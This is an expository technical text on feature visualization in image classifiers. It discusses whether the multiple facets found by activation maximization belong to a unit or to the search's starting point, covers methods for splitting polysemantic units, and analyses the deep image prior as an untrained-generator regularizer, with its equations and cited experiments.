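The user must choose the number of facets, because the method cannot discover it. With k = 10, k-means returns ten clusters for every unit, whether its photographs fall into three natural groups, thirty or none. Setting k too low merges facets and setting it too high splits them, as the three kinds of green pepper may illustrate. Nguyen and colleagues call finding the true number automatically an important open problem.

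A fixed k also complicates the finding that facets become more varied in later layers. The method makes ten images for every unit, so the evidence for this finding is how different the images look. Nguyen and colleagues judged this by eye and did not measure the differences or ask other people to sort the images.

They also hand-picked the hidden units and most of the class units that they show with several facets. These examples show that such units exist, but not what share of units have distinct facets or how often the search misses a facet. A larger display of 90 classes has one image per class, from the largest of the class's ten clusters. They point out that a cluster may be large because it contains the most typical photographs, or because it is a loose mixture that k-means failed to divide.

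In their 2019 survey, Nguyen and colleagues wrote that mean-image starts and center bias had somewhat improved the structure of the images, but depended on heuristics and added more settings to choose. They also judged that attempts to increase diversity, including their own and later ones that push several images apart, had achieved limited success. *Feature Visualization* notes that methods based on real photographs can separate facets more naturally, though they may reveal less about how a network behaves on other data.

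## Do the different images reflect the neuron or the starting point?

Nguyen and colleagues made ten "bell pepper" images in 2016, starting each search from the average of a different set of photographs. The differences between the images could therefore come from the unit or from the photographs.

If the different images reflect the neuron, its activation has several separate peaks, and the starting image only determines which one the search climbs. If they reflect the starting point, the search adds much the same pattern to every starting image, and the results differ because the starting images did.

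The images can differ only because their starting points did, as happens with a unit that computes a weighted sum, a(x) = w·x. Its gradient is w everywhere, so n steps of size η turn the starting image x₀ into x₀ + nηw. Searches from x_A and x_B therefore end in images that differ by x_A − x_B. A viewer would see two facets, although the unit detects a single pattern. Blurring does not prevent this, since a wave that repeats every 128 pixels keeps 89% of its amplitude after 100 blurs of width 1.

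Units in deep layers are not linear, and the 2016 experiments count against the view that the differences between images come only from the starting point. Searches that started from photographs replaced the objects in them, and a few units produced the same image from every start. But the clusters raise a similar problem, because k-means always returns k groups. A facet could therefore be a group within ImageNet that has no bearing on how the unit responds.

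If the facets belong to the unit rather than the starting image, a search that starts from noise should be able to find them without losing much activation. Photographs from different clusters should also excite the unit through different inputs, and separating those inputs should give a different image for each group, even without a starting photograph.

### Searching for several images at once

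*Feature Visualization* tests the first prediction by optimizing several images together and rewarding differences between them. For each image, it computes a Gram matrix from the activations in one layer:

G_ij = Σ_{x,y} A_i(x, y) A_j(x, y),

where A_i(x, y) is the activation of channel i at position (x, y). It then adds a diversity term to the objective:

C = − Σ_p Σ_{q≠p} ⟨G_p, G_q⟩ / (‖G_p‖ ‖G_q‖).

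Here p and q are two of the images, and ⟨G_p, G_q⟩ multiplies matching entries of their Gram matrices and adds up the products. The fraction is the cosine similarity of the two matrices, so the term is largest when the images have little in common. G sums over positions, so it records which channels are active together but not where, and moving an object to another part of the image barely increases the term.

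For one GoogLeNet unit, an ordinary search produced what looked like the top of a dog's head, with two eyes and downward curves. Adding a diversity term produced images without eyes and one with upward curves, which suggested that the unit mostly detects fur. The photographs that activated the unit supported this, and they included a spoon with a similar texture and colour. For another unit, the diversity term produced several kinds of ball.

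Olah and colleagues warn that optimizing images to differ from one another can introduce unrelated features, such as eyes, or make the images differ in unnatural ways. The images of balls, for example, did not separate cleanly into footballs, golf balls and tennis balls.

A feature's absence from an image is therefore better evidence about the unit than its presence. If an image without eyes still strongly excites the unit, eyes are not necessary to excite it, however the image was made. But if eyes appear in one image of a set, the diversity term may have added them. Using absence as evidence requires knowing how strongly each image excites the unit, and *Feature Visualization* shows the images without those activation values.

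### Variety at a fixed activation

Cadena, Weis and colleagues (2018), in *Diverse feature visualizations reveal invariances in early layers of deep neural networks*, controlled how much activation the search could give up. Their starting point was the complex cell, a type of neuron in the visual cortex that responds to stripes of a particular width and orientation, wherever the light and dark bands fall. The standard model of its response is

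(g₁·x)² + (g₂·x)²,

where g₁ and g₂ are two stripe patterns shifted by a quarter of a cycle. For stripes with phase φ, the response is proportional to cos²φ + sin²φ, which is always 1.

A real cell probably only approximates this. Cadena and colleagues simulated one that has a single best phase but responds at more than 80% of its maximum to every other phase. Four of six ordinary searches ended at the best phase. Such a preference may be why searches from new noise so often end in similar images, even when the unit responds almost as strongly to many others. The fc6 unit that produced a turtle with goggles from every starting image in 2016 may be a similar case. That result shows that the starting image had little influence, but it doesn't show that the unit has only one facet.

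To find the other images, Cadena and colleagues started six images from white noise and maximized

Σ_i a(x_i) + α Σ_i log P(x_i) + λ min_{i≠j} d(x_i, x_j).

P is the probability that a separate network, trained on small photographs, assigns to the image. The distance d compares the activations that two images produce in the preceding convolutional layer. Unlike the Gram matrix, d depends on position, so it can detect a shift in phase.

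The last term uses the smallest distance between any two images because an average can be high even when some images are duplicates. For example, six images in two opposite clumps on a circle have the same average squared distance as six spaced evenly around it. The smallest distance is zero if any two images are identical. In the simulated cell, the six images spread evenly over all phases.

Cadena and colleagues then tried increasing values of λ for each unit in VGG-19 and kept the largest one for which the average activation stayed above 90% of its maximum. In one layer with 256 channels, the smallest distance between images was 2 to 100 times as large as in searches without the diversity term. The largest increases are hard to interpret, because the ratio is also huge when the searches without the term produce near-duplicates. Because the 90% threshold applies to the average, one of six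 images could fall almost to 40% if the other five stayed at 100%.

Two comparisons support the view that the variety belongs to the units. In a network with the same architecture but random weights, the images could vary much less before the activation fell, so the variety is not just a product of the search or the architecture. ResNet-50, trained on the same photographs, also gave less variety than VGG-19 on average, and its early layers had hardly any units that ignored phase. The same procedure thus gave different results for different trained weights.

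The variety took two main forms. Some VGG-19 units responded to a texture, such as a dark grid, anywhere in their field of view. Others responded only to a shape in a particular place, but still did so when the shape was slightly deformed or changed colour. To measure the first kind, Cadena and colleagues optimized a larger image so that every crop of it would excite the unit. This worked for texture units but destroyed shapes, so a unit that detects a circular pattern with rays produced only a field of edges. Maximizing a whole channel, which is a common choice, has much the same effect and can hide what a single neuron detects.

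These results are good evidence that facets can exist even when the optimization doesn't start from photographs. However, the results only cover early layers, where the images differ in phase, shape and colour. They don't cover the late layers where the 2016 method found shop fronts and produce shelves.

### When is a facet a separate concept?

Red and green peppers are facets of one concept. Another GoogLeNet unit in *Feature Visualization* responded to cats, foxes and car bodies, which is harder to describe as one concept. Units like this are polysemantic. A neuron is monosemantic, according to AISafety.info's *What are polysemantic neurons*, if a single feature determines whether it activates strongly.

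A common explanation of polysemantic units is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* describes three ways a neuron could respond to unrelated concepts without superposition.

Whether two concepts are unrelated also depends on the viewer. *PURE* (Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues, 2024) describes a ResNet-50 unit that responds to toy windmills and dogs' ears. The unit is polysemantic if we go by objects, but both objects contain triangles, and the unit may be detecting those. Tracing how each picture excites the unit might settle this, but looking at the pictures cannot.

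### Clustering by what excites the unit

PURE assumes that a unit uses different inputs for different concepts. For each of the 100 images that excite a unit most, it computes how much every unit i in the layer below contributed:

R_i = A_i · ∂a/∂A_i,

where A_i is the activation of unit i and a is that of the unit under study. K-means then divides the 100 lists of contributions into two groups, which Dreyer and colleagues treat as two "virtual" units. The network itself does not change.

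An earlier method, by O'Mahony and colleagues, clusters the images by all the activations in the unit's layer. Those activations depend on everything in the photograph, including things that the unit ignores. Suppose a unit has a weight of 2 for fur, 2 for grids and 0 for sky. A dog outdoors and a dog indoors give different activations because of the sky, but their contributions to the unit are the same. Dreyer and colleagues saw this problem in a unit for vegetation on the horizon, whose images were farther apart in activation space when they contained different aeroplanes or boats.

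The 2016 method also clustered the images for hidden units by activations in the unit's own layer, so some clusters may reflect backgrounds that don't affect the unit. For class units, it used activations in the layer below but didn't multiply each one by its weight for the class, so some of those clusters may also reflect irrelevant backgrounds.

To compare the two ways of clustering, Dreyer and colleagues cropped each photograph to the part that excited the unit and measured distances between the crops with CLIP. Crops in the same cluster should be close together, and crops in different clusters far apart. On ResNet-34, ResNet-50 and ResNet-101, clustering by contributions did better than clustering by activations for every number of clusters from two to five. On ResNet-101, it came close to clustering the crops by their appearance with DINOv2, another large image network.

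Most units did not split clearly. In the layer before the class scores of ResNet-50, only a few hundred of the 2,048 units showed a large improvement when divided in two. One of them responded to both printed letters and orcas. K-means also divided units that responded to a single concept, such as chains. PURE made mistakes when many of the images came from one class, because those images had such similar contributions that they formed their own group.

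CLIP is an imperfect measure here, since it puts the windmills and the dogs' ears in different groups even if the unit responds to the same triangles in both. The comparison still supports the second prediction for some units, because their photographs fall into groups that excite them through different inputs. It does not test whether a search would find those groups, since PURE illustrates them with crops of real photographs.

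### One optimized image per cluster

*VITAL* produces a synthetic image for each cluster. To separate a hidden unit's concepts, Görgün, Schiele and Fischer clustered 1,000 image patches with k-means and used 50 of them as references for each image. They also clustered all the training photographs of three ImageNet classes and made an image from the 50 photographs nearest each cluster's centre. On a t-SNE map, these images were spread across the different groups of photographs.

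That outcome is weak evidence about the unit. Because *VITAL* matches the features of its references instead of maximizing activation, different references should lead to different images even if the unit responds to them in the same way. For class units, the objective does not include the unit's score. For hidden units, VITAL weights each feature by its relevance to the unit, so the unit has some influence on the image.

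In one experiment, corrupting the reference images made the synthetic images harder for CLIP to recognize. At the heaviest of three levels of corruption, CLIP recognized the intended class in 47.3% of the synthetic images, down from 66.6%. ResNet-50, the network that the images were meant to explain, still assigned 99.9% of them to the right class. The references had changed the images in ways that barely affected the network's decision. When Görgün and colleagues chose references at random, without regard to the class or the unit, the images were no longer coherent.

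VITAL's images for each cluster are therefore best understood as summaries of how the network represents that group of photographs. They can help a viewer see what the cluster contains, but they depend on the choice of clusters, so they cannot be used to confirm it.

### Are the clusters better than chance?

In *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions*, Gupta and Kumar (2025) tried to measure whether a unit's clusters are due to more than chance. For each unit of a ResNet-50, they took the 50 patches from Tiny-ImageNet (a smaller version of ImageNet) that activated it most and encoded them with CLIP. They then used k-means to divide the patches into two to five clusters, choosing the number that separated them best.

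The index combines three scores. S measures how well separated the clusters are, Q how closely they match the class labels, and D how clearly a text description fits each cluster. Gupta and Kumar compare each score with 20 values from randomized data, called a null distribution:

Ŝ = 1 / (1 + exp(−(S − μ) / σ)),

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the randomized values. They do the same for Q and D, and the index is the product Ŝ·Q̂·D̂. A unit at chance level gets 0.5 for each part, or 0.125 overall.

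A randomly chosen real unit in the last block of layers scored higher than a randomized one 98.7% of the time, compared with 94.0% in the block before it. Scores were also higher in the last block, which Gupta and Kumar take as a sign that polysemanticity increases with depth.

The calibration has a serious problem. The paper randomizes S by rotating all 50 CLIP vectors together, which leaves every distance between them unchanged. K-means should then find equally good clusters, so the randomized data should score the same as the real data. Yet the paper reports that S alone separates real from randomized data perfectly. Either the code differs from the paper's description, or something other than the clusters causes the result.

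Comparing against patches chosen without regard to the unit would also be a more relevant null for testing whether the facets belong to the unit, because any 50 patches of photographs form groups to some extent. The score D does not help to distinguish facets from separate concepts either, because it measures how well one description fits a cluster and does not compare the descriptions of two clusters.

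Gupta and Kumar also ran a more direct test on ten high-scoring units. Replacing the patch of an image that most excited the unit with another patch from the same cluster raised the activation by 0.15 on average, relative to the unit's typical range, while a patch from the unit's other cluster lowered it. They conclude that the clusters are causally relevant. But the drop is puzzling, because a polysemantic unit should respond strongly to both clusters, since both come from its 50 most exciting patches. A mismatch between the new patch and its surroundings might explain the drop.

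The ranking of units was not very stable. Rankings based on 40 patches had a correlation of 0.42 with those based on 50, and replacing the text encoder gave a correlation of 0.21 for D. The index may be useful for finding units to examine, but it is weak evidence about any particular unit.

*SPICE* (Lee, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) sets the number of clusters automatically for each neuron, which removes one arbitrary choice from the 2016 method. It also does not rely on propagation rules written for one architecture, so Lee and colleagues could compare polysemanticity in convolutional networks and transformers. The automatic count still describes how the selected images group together, and a search from a neutral start would be needed to show whether each group has its own peak.

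### Splitting the unit itself

In the most direct test so far, Hesse, Fischer and colleagues (2025) divided a channel's incoming weights between two new channels and then ran activation maximization on each (*Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks*).

Their method first finds a channel that matters for two classes and averages the contributions of the layer below over the training images of each class. If the two lists of contributions have a cosine similarity below 0.5, it treats the channel as polysemantic and splits it. The first new channel drops only the weights that contribute mainly to the second class, and the second drops only those that contribute mainly to the first. Weights that don't clearly belong to either class now appear in both, so a third channel contains only those weights and the network subtracts it. The total equals the original channel,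 so the network's output stays the same.

One ResNet-50 channel responded to both digital clocks and cauliflowers, with a similarity of 0.47. Hesse and colleagues visualized it with MACO, which does not start from a photograph. The original channel's image contained parts of both objects, while the two new channels' images each showed mostly one. A faint cauliflower pattern remained in the clock image, perhaps because the two new channels still shared many weights.

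They also used validation photographs to measure the responses of all the channels in that layer that met their definition. The table gives each new channel's average activation as a percentage of the original channel's.

| Photographs | First new channel | Second new channel |
|---|---|---|
| First class | 114% | −9% |
| Second class | −21% | 125% |

The photographs determined how to divide the weights but did not supply the starting image, so the clock and the cauliflower reflect something in the channel's weights, at least in this example. The method needs class labels and handles two concepts at a time, so it is less informative about units that respond to textures or parts that many classes share.

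*DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026) removed the need for labels. It clusters the contributions with HDBSCAN, an algorithm that looks for dense groups and sets their number automatically. DUNE then assigns each weight to the group or groups that use it most, or divides it equally among all of them if none stands out, so the new units always add up to the original. Unlike k-means, HDBSCAN can leave a unit whole. In one test on a DINOv2 vision transformer, DUNE split 673 of a layer's 768 units.

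The new units were more coherent than the old ones. The average similarity of the images that most excite a unit rose from 36.2 to 64.9 on a scale from 0 to 100. Three runs on the same data produced units that were 91.7% similar on average. Bağcı and colleagues also split the weights at random, and these units did substantially worse, so the improvement does not come merely from having more units.

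The experiment with clocks and cauliflowers has no such control. Splitting any unit's weights in two would probably produce two different optimized images, so a comparison with random splits is needed to show how much of the difference comes from the concepts. Bağcı and colleagues made random splits but illustrated their units with photographs, so their results don't show this for activation maximization.

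## How does a network with random weights act as a prior?

A search that starts from photographs, or matches their features, can leave traces of those photographs in its result. The deep image prior uses no photographs. Its search adjusts the weights of a second convolutional network rather than pixel values, and that network's output is the image.

In *Deep Image Prior*, Ulyanov, Vedaldi and Lempitsky (2020) developed the method mainly to repair damaged photographs, but also applied it to activation maximization. There was some reason to expect it to help, since Nguyen and colleagues suggest in their 2019 survey that the scattered pieces of bell pepper in many optimized images may result partly from searching in image space, not only from what the classifier learned.

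### Untrained, but not frozen

The image is x = f_θ(z), where f is the second network (the generator), θ is the list of its weights and z is its input. The input is a block of random numbers with the same height and width as the picture. The search draws z once and then keeps it fixed. The weights also start out random, and activation maximization becomes

θ* = arg max_θ a(f_θ(z)), with x* = f_θ*(z).

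Each step runs as follows:

1. Run the generator on z to get the current image.
2. Run the classifier on that image and read off the unit's activation.
3. Run backpropagation through the classifier to the pixels, then through the generator to its weights.
4. Change the generator's weights so that the activation rises. The classifier's weights stay fixed, as usual.

"Random-weight" here means that nobody has trained the generator on a collection of images. The weights are random only at the start, and the search changes them at every step to produce a single picture. For the next picture, it starts again from new random weights.

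Some related methods do freeze the generator. *Pooling-Based Context Modeling for Convolution-Free Deep Image Prior* (2026) describes one, Deep Random Projector, which keeps the random weights fixed and optimizes the input z instead.

The prior has to come from the route that gradient ascent takes through the possible images, because some setting of the network's weights will produce almost any image, including static. Most of the generators that Ulyanov and colleagues used have several million weights, far more than the 154,587 numbers in a 227 by 227 colour image.

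### How the weights filter the gradient

Let J be the matrix of derivatives of the image with respect to the weights, with one row for each pixel value and one column for each weight. Let ∇a be the ordinary gradient of the activation with respect to the pixels. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to the weights is Jᵀ∇a, so a step of size η changes the weights by

Δθ = ηJᵀ∇a.

If the step is small, the image changes by about JΔθ, which gives

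x ← x + ηJJᵀ∇a.

A search over pixels would use x ← x + η∇a. For a small step, the generator only multiplies the gradient by JJᵀ, a matrix that does not depend on the classifier. In *Understanding Untrained Deep Models for Inverse Problems*, Alkhouri, Bell and colleagues (2025) derive the same update for image restoration and call the matrix by its usual name, the neural tangent kernel.

The entry of JJᵀ for two pixels p and q is

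K_pq = Σ_k (∂x_p/∂θ_k)(∂x_q/∂θ_k),

where k runs over the weights. It is large if the weights that brighten p also brighten q. The step changes pixel p by η Σ_q K_pq ∂a/∂x_q, a weighted sum of the gradient over the whole picture. In a typical generator, neighbouring pixels depend on the weights in similar ways. If the gradient pushes one pixel up and the next one down, the two pushes mostly cancel. If it pushes a whole region up, they reinforce each other.

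Update blurring is the special case in which JJᵀ is a Gaussian blur. Suppose the generator has one weight per pixel and only blurs its weights, so that x = G_s * θ. Then J and Jᵀ are both Gaussian blurs of width s, and JJᵀ applies that blur twice. Since variances add, setting s = σ/√2 gives exactly a Gaussian blur of width σ on each update. In *Differentiable Image Parameterizations*, Mordvintsev, Pezzotti and colleagues (2018) state more generally that transforming the gradient in this way is equivalent to optimizing a different parameterization of the image.

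The deep image prior also shares the main weakness of update blurring. If changes to the weights can move the image in every direction, the search can converge to the same images as a search over pixels, including noisy ones.

A Gaussian stays the same throughout the search, whereas J changes with the weights. Ulyanov and colleagues used Adam, which rescales each weight's gradient and so makes the filter closer to JDJᵀ, where D is a diagonal matrix of positive scaling factors.

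For a simple generator, we can calculate the filter. Heckel and Soltanolkotabi (2019), in *Denoising and Regularization via Exploiting the Structural Bias of Convolutional Generators*, analysed a network with two layers,

G(C) = ReLU(UC)v,

where C holds the adjustable weights, U is a convolution with a fixed kernel, ReLU sets negative values to zero and v is a fixed list of positive and negative numbers. They showed that if the network is wide enough, JJᵀ approximately multiplies each wave in the picture by its own factor σ_i², which depends only on the kernel. The table applies their formula to a single row of pixels and the kernel (½, 1, ½), which bilinear upsampling uses. It gives each factor relative to the factor for uniform brightness.

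| Period of the wave (pixels) | Gaussian blur of the update, σ = 1 | Two-layer untrained network |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 8 | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| 4 | 0.29 | 0.38 |
| 2 | 0.007 | 0.10 |

This small network smooths the gradient slightly less than a one-pixel blur. Deeper generators can smooth much more because they apply such kernels at several resolutions. In a layer at a sixteenth of the final resolution, the same three-value kernel spreads a change over about 48 pixels of the picture.

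### Which images does the generator produce quickly?

Ulyanov and colleagues showed the effect of the generator without a classifier by fitting it to fixed target images, minimizing ‖f_θ(z) − x₀‖². The targets were a photograph, the same photograph with noise added, the photograph with its pixels shuffled, and white noise. The error fell much faster for the two recognizable photographs than for the shuffled pixels or the white noise. The shuffled photograph has the same pixel values as the original, so the difference between those two comes entirely from how the pixels are arranged.

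Heckel and Soltanolkotabi explain this with the factors σ_i². When the network fits a target, the share of wave i that is still missing after t steps is about

(1 − ησ_i²)^t.

Suppose ησ_i² is 0.1 for a coarse wave and 0.001 for a fine one. After 50 steps, the network has reproduced 99.5% of the coarse wave and 5% of the fine one. It needs about 3,000 steps to reproduce 95% of the fine wave. The network fits photographs sooner than white noise because photographs consist mostly of coarse waves, while white noise contains coarse and fine waves equally.

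Their proof requires two layers and an extremely large number of channels. They also checked a four-layer network numerically. The patterns it learned fastest were close to coarse waves, and remained so after 3,500 steps. In *A Bayesian Perspective on the Deep Image Prior*, Cheng, Gadelha and colleagues (2019) found that the prior becomes a stationary Gaussian process in the same limit of infinitely many channels. This is a standard model of random images in which the correlation between two pixels depends only on their relative positions.

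These results concern fitting a target, but activation maximization has no target. If the gradient stayed constant, both waves in the example would keep growing, and the ratio of the coarse wave to the fine one would stay 100 times as large as it was in the gradient. In fitting, the fine wave catches up because the coarse one stops growing when it matches the target. The fine wave can also catch up in activation maximization if the gradient for the coarse wave shrinks, for instance because making a region greener no longer increases the unit's activation.

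The prior also favours coarse patterns whether or not they look natural. Chakrabarty and Maji (2019), in *The Spectral Bias of the Deep Image Prior*, showed this by adding coarse noise to two finely detailed photographs. After 20 steps, the generator had reproduced the noise but not the detail, and after 500 steps it had reproduced everything, without producing either clean photograph at any point.

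Ulyanov and colleagues suspect that the prior involves more than smoothness. A convolutional network applies the same filters everywhere, which tends to make different parts of its output resemble one another. When the researchers used the generator to fill holes in photographs, it continued textures from the surrounding area, although they did not expect it to fill in something like a missing face. This could both help and hurt activation maximization, because reusing filters makes textures consistent but does nothing to discourage a picture full of repeated fragments.

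### Depth, skip connections and upsampling

The generator is not trained, so all the information in the prior comes from its design. Most of the designs in *Deep Image Prior* have an hourglass shape, in which the first half shrinks the input in stages and the second half enlarges it. Some also have skip connections, which carry values directly from the first half to the second, bypassing the coarsest layers.

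Ulyanov and colleagues examined the images that convolutional networks produce with random weights, before any optimization. The images had patterns in a distinctive palette rather than static, and the scale of the patterns depended on the number of layers. Networks with skip connections produced images that, like photographs, had patterns at several scales.

The best design depended on the task. Skip connections worked well in most restoration experiments, but they did serious harm when the network had to fill a large hole. Deeper networks without them did better there. In a test on photographs with real camera noise, the hourglass network reached a peak signal-to-noise ratio of 41.95 decibels (higher means closer to the clean photograph). A U-Net, which has wider skip connections, reached 35.05, and a ResNet reached 31.95. Ulyanov and colleagues speculate that the U-Net's wide connections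 made its prior too weak and that the ResNet's prior was too strong.

Later studies suggest that upsampling, which enlarges the picture between layers, matters most. Standard upsampling inserts zeros between the existing values and then smooths the result with a fixed filter. Heckel and Soltanolkotabi found that generators with fixed smoothing filters fitted a medical test image much faster than they fitted noise. Generators that had to learn all their filters fitted the image only slightly faster than noise, and this advantage disappeared as the number of weights increased. According to *Compressive sensing with un-trained neural networks* (2020), the network still works as an image prior without the shrinking half, the skip connections or any learned filter wider than one pixel.

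In *The Devil is in the Upsampling*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) reached a similar conclusion from denoising experiments. A network whose learned filters covered only a single pixel could still remove noise if it had upsampling layers. Without them it did far worse, and making it smaller did not compensate. Stronger smoothing also slowed the search. On finely textured images, the best result came after 2,424 steps with nearest-neighbour upsampling, which repeats pixels, and after 4,957 steps with the strongest smoothing filter they tried.

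A deeper hourglass network smooths more because it contains more upsampling layers. Liu and colleagues compared 7,424 designs and found that skip connections made deep networks behave more like shallow ones, probably because some of the signal passes through fewer upsampling layers.

Convolution itself has some effect on which patterns a network learns first. Chakrabarty and Maji fitted networks to a one-dimensional signal made of two waves, with 5 and 50 cycles. A convolutional network learned the coarse wave after 45 steps and the fine one after 151, while a fully connected network learned both at the same rate. But with 1,280 channels per layer, the convolutional network usually learned the fine wave first. In *On Measuring and Controlling the Spectral Bias of the Deep Image Prior*, Shi, Mettes and colleagues (2021) also saw coarse patterns appear first in a network without upsampling,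 although fine ones followed sooner and the best result was worse than with upsampling.

Shi and colleagues then replaced the generator's fixed smoothing filter with a Gaussian blur of adjustable width. A width of 0.5 worked best for denoising. Results were worse with no blur, and the search was slow with a width of 1. An untrained generator therefore has a blur setting too, though in most designs the choice of upsampling and the number of layers determine it implicitly.

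### Class images for AlexNet and VGG-16

For activation maximization, Ulyanov and colleagues used an hourglass generator with six levels. They list the following settings.

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Input z | 32 channels of uniform random numbers between 0 and 0.1 |
| Channels at each level | 16, 32, 64, 128, 128, 128 |
| Filter width at each level (pixels) | 5, 3, 5, 5, 3, 5 |
| Skip connections | 4 channels each, at four of the levels |
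| Upsampling | bilinear |
| Optimizer | Adam, learning rate 0.001 |
| Steps | 3,100 |
| Noise added to z at each step | standard deviation 0.03 |

The added noise varies as much as z itself, since uniform numbers between 0 and 0.1 have a standard deviation of about 0.029. *Unsupervised Learning with Stein's Unbiased Risk Estimator* (2018) shows that when the network is fitting a target, this kind of noise acts like an extra penalty on how sharply the output changes with z. That derivation relies on a squared error, which activation maximization does not have. Here the noise probably works more like jitter, since the weights have to turn many slightly different inputs into images that excite the unit.

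The units were class scores before softmax in two networks, AlexNet and the deeper VGG-16. For four classes (black swan, goose, frog and cheeseburger), Ulyanov and colleagues show an image made with the deep image prior next to one made with total variation. They judge the AlexNet images more natural and easier to interpret with the deep image prior, but write that the effect is less clear for VGG-16. They also show AlexNet images for several dozen randomly selected classes, which is better evidence than hand-picked examples, but without total-variation images for comparison.

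The comparison is informal. The authors judged eight pairs of images themselves and do not report how strongly any image excited its unit, so an image that looks better might have a lower activation.

It is also unclear how strong the competing prior was. Ulyanov and colleagues attribute the total variation prior to Mahendran and Vedaldi, but the default in that work was the squared-slope penalty. If Ulyanov and colleagues kept that default, they compared the deep image prior with something close to a Gaussian blur.

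"Deep Image Prior" reports a similar experiment on inversion. On AlexNet, the deep image prior gave much clearer reconstructions than total variation, especially from the fully connected layers fc6 and fc7, where total variation still left noise. Reconstructions from a network trained for inversion tended to look like blurry averages. The deep image prior also improved inversion on VGG-19, so the weaker result for VGG-16 class images may be due more to the difficulty of maximizing a single unit in a deep network than to the prior.

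The method's main advantage is that its untrained generator contains no information about frogs or cheeseburgers, so if a frog appears in the image, its shape must come from the classifier. This is harder to conclude when the generator was trained on photographs. However, researchers chose the designs of untrained generators partly because those designs produce natural-looking pictures.

### When should the search stop?

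The generator can eventually produce noise, so users of the deep image prior normally stop the search early. When Ulyanov and colleagues restored a JPEG-compressed cartoon, the result after 2,400 steps lacked most of the compression defects, but by 50,000 steps the generator had reproduced the defects.

The right moment to stop is hard to predict even in restoration. Alkhouri and colleagues removed noise from four photographs of cats and found that each had a different best stopping point, even with the same generator, starting weights and optimizer. They could find these points only because they had the clean originals. *A Principled Self-Referenced Early Stopping Approach for Deep Image Prior* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) still describes early stopping as essential, and shows how to stop at nearly the best moment using two independently noisy copies of the damaged picture.

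Activation maximization has no damaged picture to fit. In restoration, the error cannot fall below zero, but an activation has no target value at which to stop. A researcher could stop at a threshold, such as the highest activation that any photograph produces. This would prevent extreme activations, but an image can reach the threshold and still contain noise. Ulyanov and colleagues ran 3,100 steps for every class. The number of steps is part of the prior, just as the blur width is in other methods, and they do not show how the class images change if the search runs for longer.

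One alternative is a generator that cannot produce most noise. Heckel and Soltanolkotabi tested a version of the deep decoder, a simplified generator with fixed smoothing filters. This version has five layers of 128 channels each, and uses about 82,000 weights to produce a picture of 786,432 numbers. On 100 noisy ImageNet photographs, it averaged 27.84 decibels without early stopping, compared with 28.08 for a larger version that they stopped early. A small generator restricts which images are possible, no matter how many steps the optimization runs. Liu and colleagues caution that a small network can still fit noise if its design is unsuitable.

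Another option is to limit the weights of a larger generator. Shi and colleagues capped how much each convolutional layer can amplify its input, which prevented the generator from fitting much of the fine noise. They stopped training when the ratio of blurriness to sharpness in the output settled. This rule uses only the output image, so it could in principle work for activation maximization, but they tested it on restoration and image enhancement. The rule fails without the cap because the output keeps getting sharper until the generator has reproduced the whole target.

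### Random weights in the network being inverted

He, Wang and Hopcroft (2016), in *A Powerful Generative Model Using Random Weights for the Deep Image Representation*, also used random weights, but in the network being inverted. They replaced the trained weights of VGG-19 with random ones, kept those fixed, and inverted the network by optimizing pixels, without a generator.

| Method | Where the random weights are | What the search changes |
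|---|---|---|
| Ulyanov and colleagues | in a generator that produces the image | the generator's weights |
| Deep Random Projector | in a generator that produces the image | the generator's input |
| He and colleagues | in the network that receives the image | the pixels |

They started from white noise and, without a regularizer, searched for an image whose activations in one layer matched those of a photograph. With random weights, they recovered the photograph almost perfectly from any of the 16 convolutional layers, and rough outlines even from the first two fully connected layers. With trained weights, the results were worse, and the last pooling layer barely gave outlines. For one deep layer, 100 steps on the random network produced a better picture than 2,000 steps on the trained one, and doubling the latter to 4,000 brought no improvement.

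For each layer in turn, He and colleagues drew several sets of random weights and kept the set that best reconstructed a picture of a monkey. They also tried purely random weights, without this selection, on one photograph. These gave a smaller reconstruction error than the trained network, but a larger one than the selected weights.

A clear inversion shows that the layer's activations still contain enough information to determine the picture. It is not evidence that the network has learned anything, because an untrained network of the same design can preserve more of that information. This may be because training teaches a classifier to discard details that do not affect the class, which makes its activations harder to invert.

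He and colleagues go further and conjecture that the success of deep visualization comes mainly from network structure, not training. Their experiments with random weights support this for inversion and, to some extent, for copying textures and artistic styles. They did not try activation maximization, for which the argument is much weaker. In inversion, the original photograph supplies the content, whereas activation maximization is given only a unit to maximize. A unit called "frog" in an untrained network has no connection to frogs, and maximizing it could only reveal a pattern determined by the network's random weights.

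### Networks that turn coordinates into colours

Mordvintsev and colleagues tried another kind of untrained generator, called a compositional pattern producing network (CPPN). It takes the coordinates of one pixel and returns that pixel's colour:

(x, y) → (r, g, b).

Running the network on every position in a grid gives a picture, and a finer grid gives the same picture at a higher resolution. As with the deep image prior, the weights start random, and the search adjusts them by backpropagation through the classifier and the image.

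A CPPN produces smooth pictures without upsampling or filters that combine neighbouring pixels. Neighbouring pixels have nearly the same coordinates, so a network with moderate weights gives them nearly the same colour. A change to the weights therefore affects neighbouring pixels in a similar way, which again makes JJᵀ a smoothing filter.

The images look like abstract paintings made with beams of light. Large patterns appear first and details later, and deeper networks produce finer details. Mordvintsev and colleagues note that the activation function, the nonlinear step between layers, also strongly affects the result. They present the technique as a tool for both art and visualization, but do not test whether the pictures help people understand a unit.

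Coordinate networks can smooth images to an extreme degree. In a denoising experiment by Chakrabarty and Maji, a convolutional generator began to reproduce noise after about 500 steps. A coordinate network took 50,000 steps, and even then it produced only a blurred version of the noise. Its best results were still about as good as the convolutional generator's, averaging 27.58 and 27.47 decibels respectively over nine images. *Fourier-CPPNs for Image Synthesis* (2019) also describes CPPN images as overly smooth and lacking fine detail. A coordinate network may therefore hide a unit's response to fine texture, as repeated blurring does.

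### Uses in 2025 and 2026

Research on the deep image prior continues, but mostly for image restoration. Untrained generators seem to be rare in recent work on activation maximization. Flovik, for example, optimized pixels directly in 2025. Slowness may be one reason, since Ulyanov and colleagues report that their method takes several minutes per image.

Onoo, Nagano and Kamitani (2025) used the prior for inversion in *Readout Representation*, reconstructing images from the activations of VGG19, CLIP and DINOv2. They wanted to reduce fine-grained artefacts without a pretrained generator, which might have added details that the activations did not contain.

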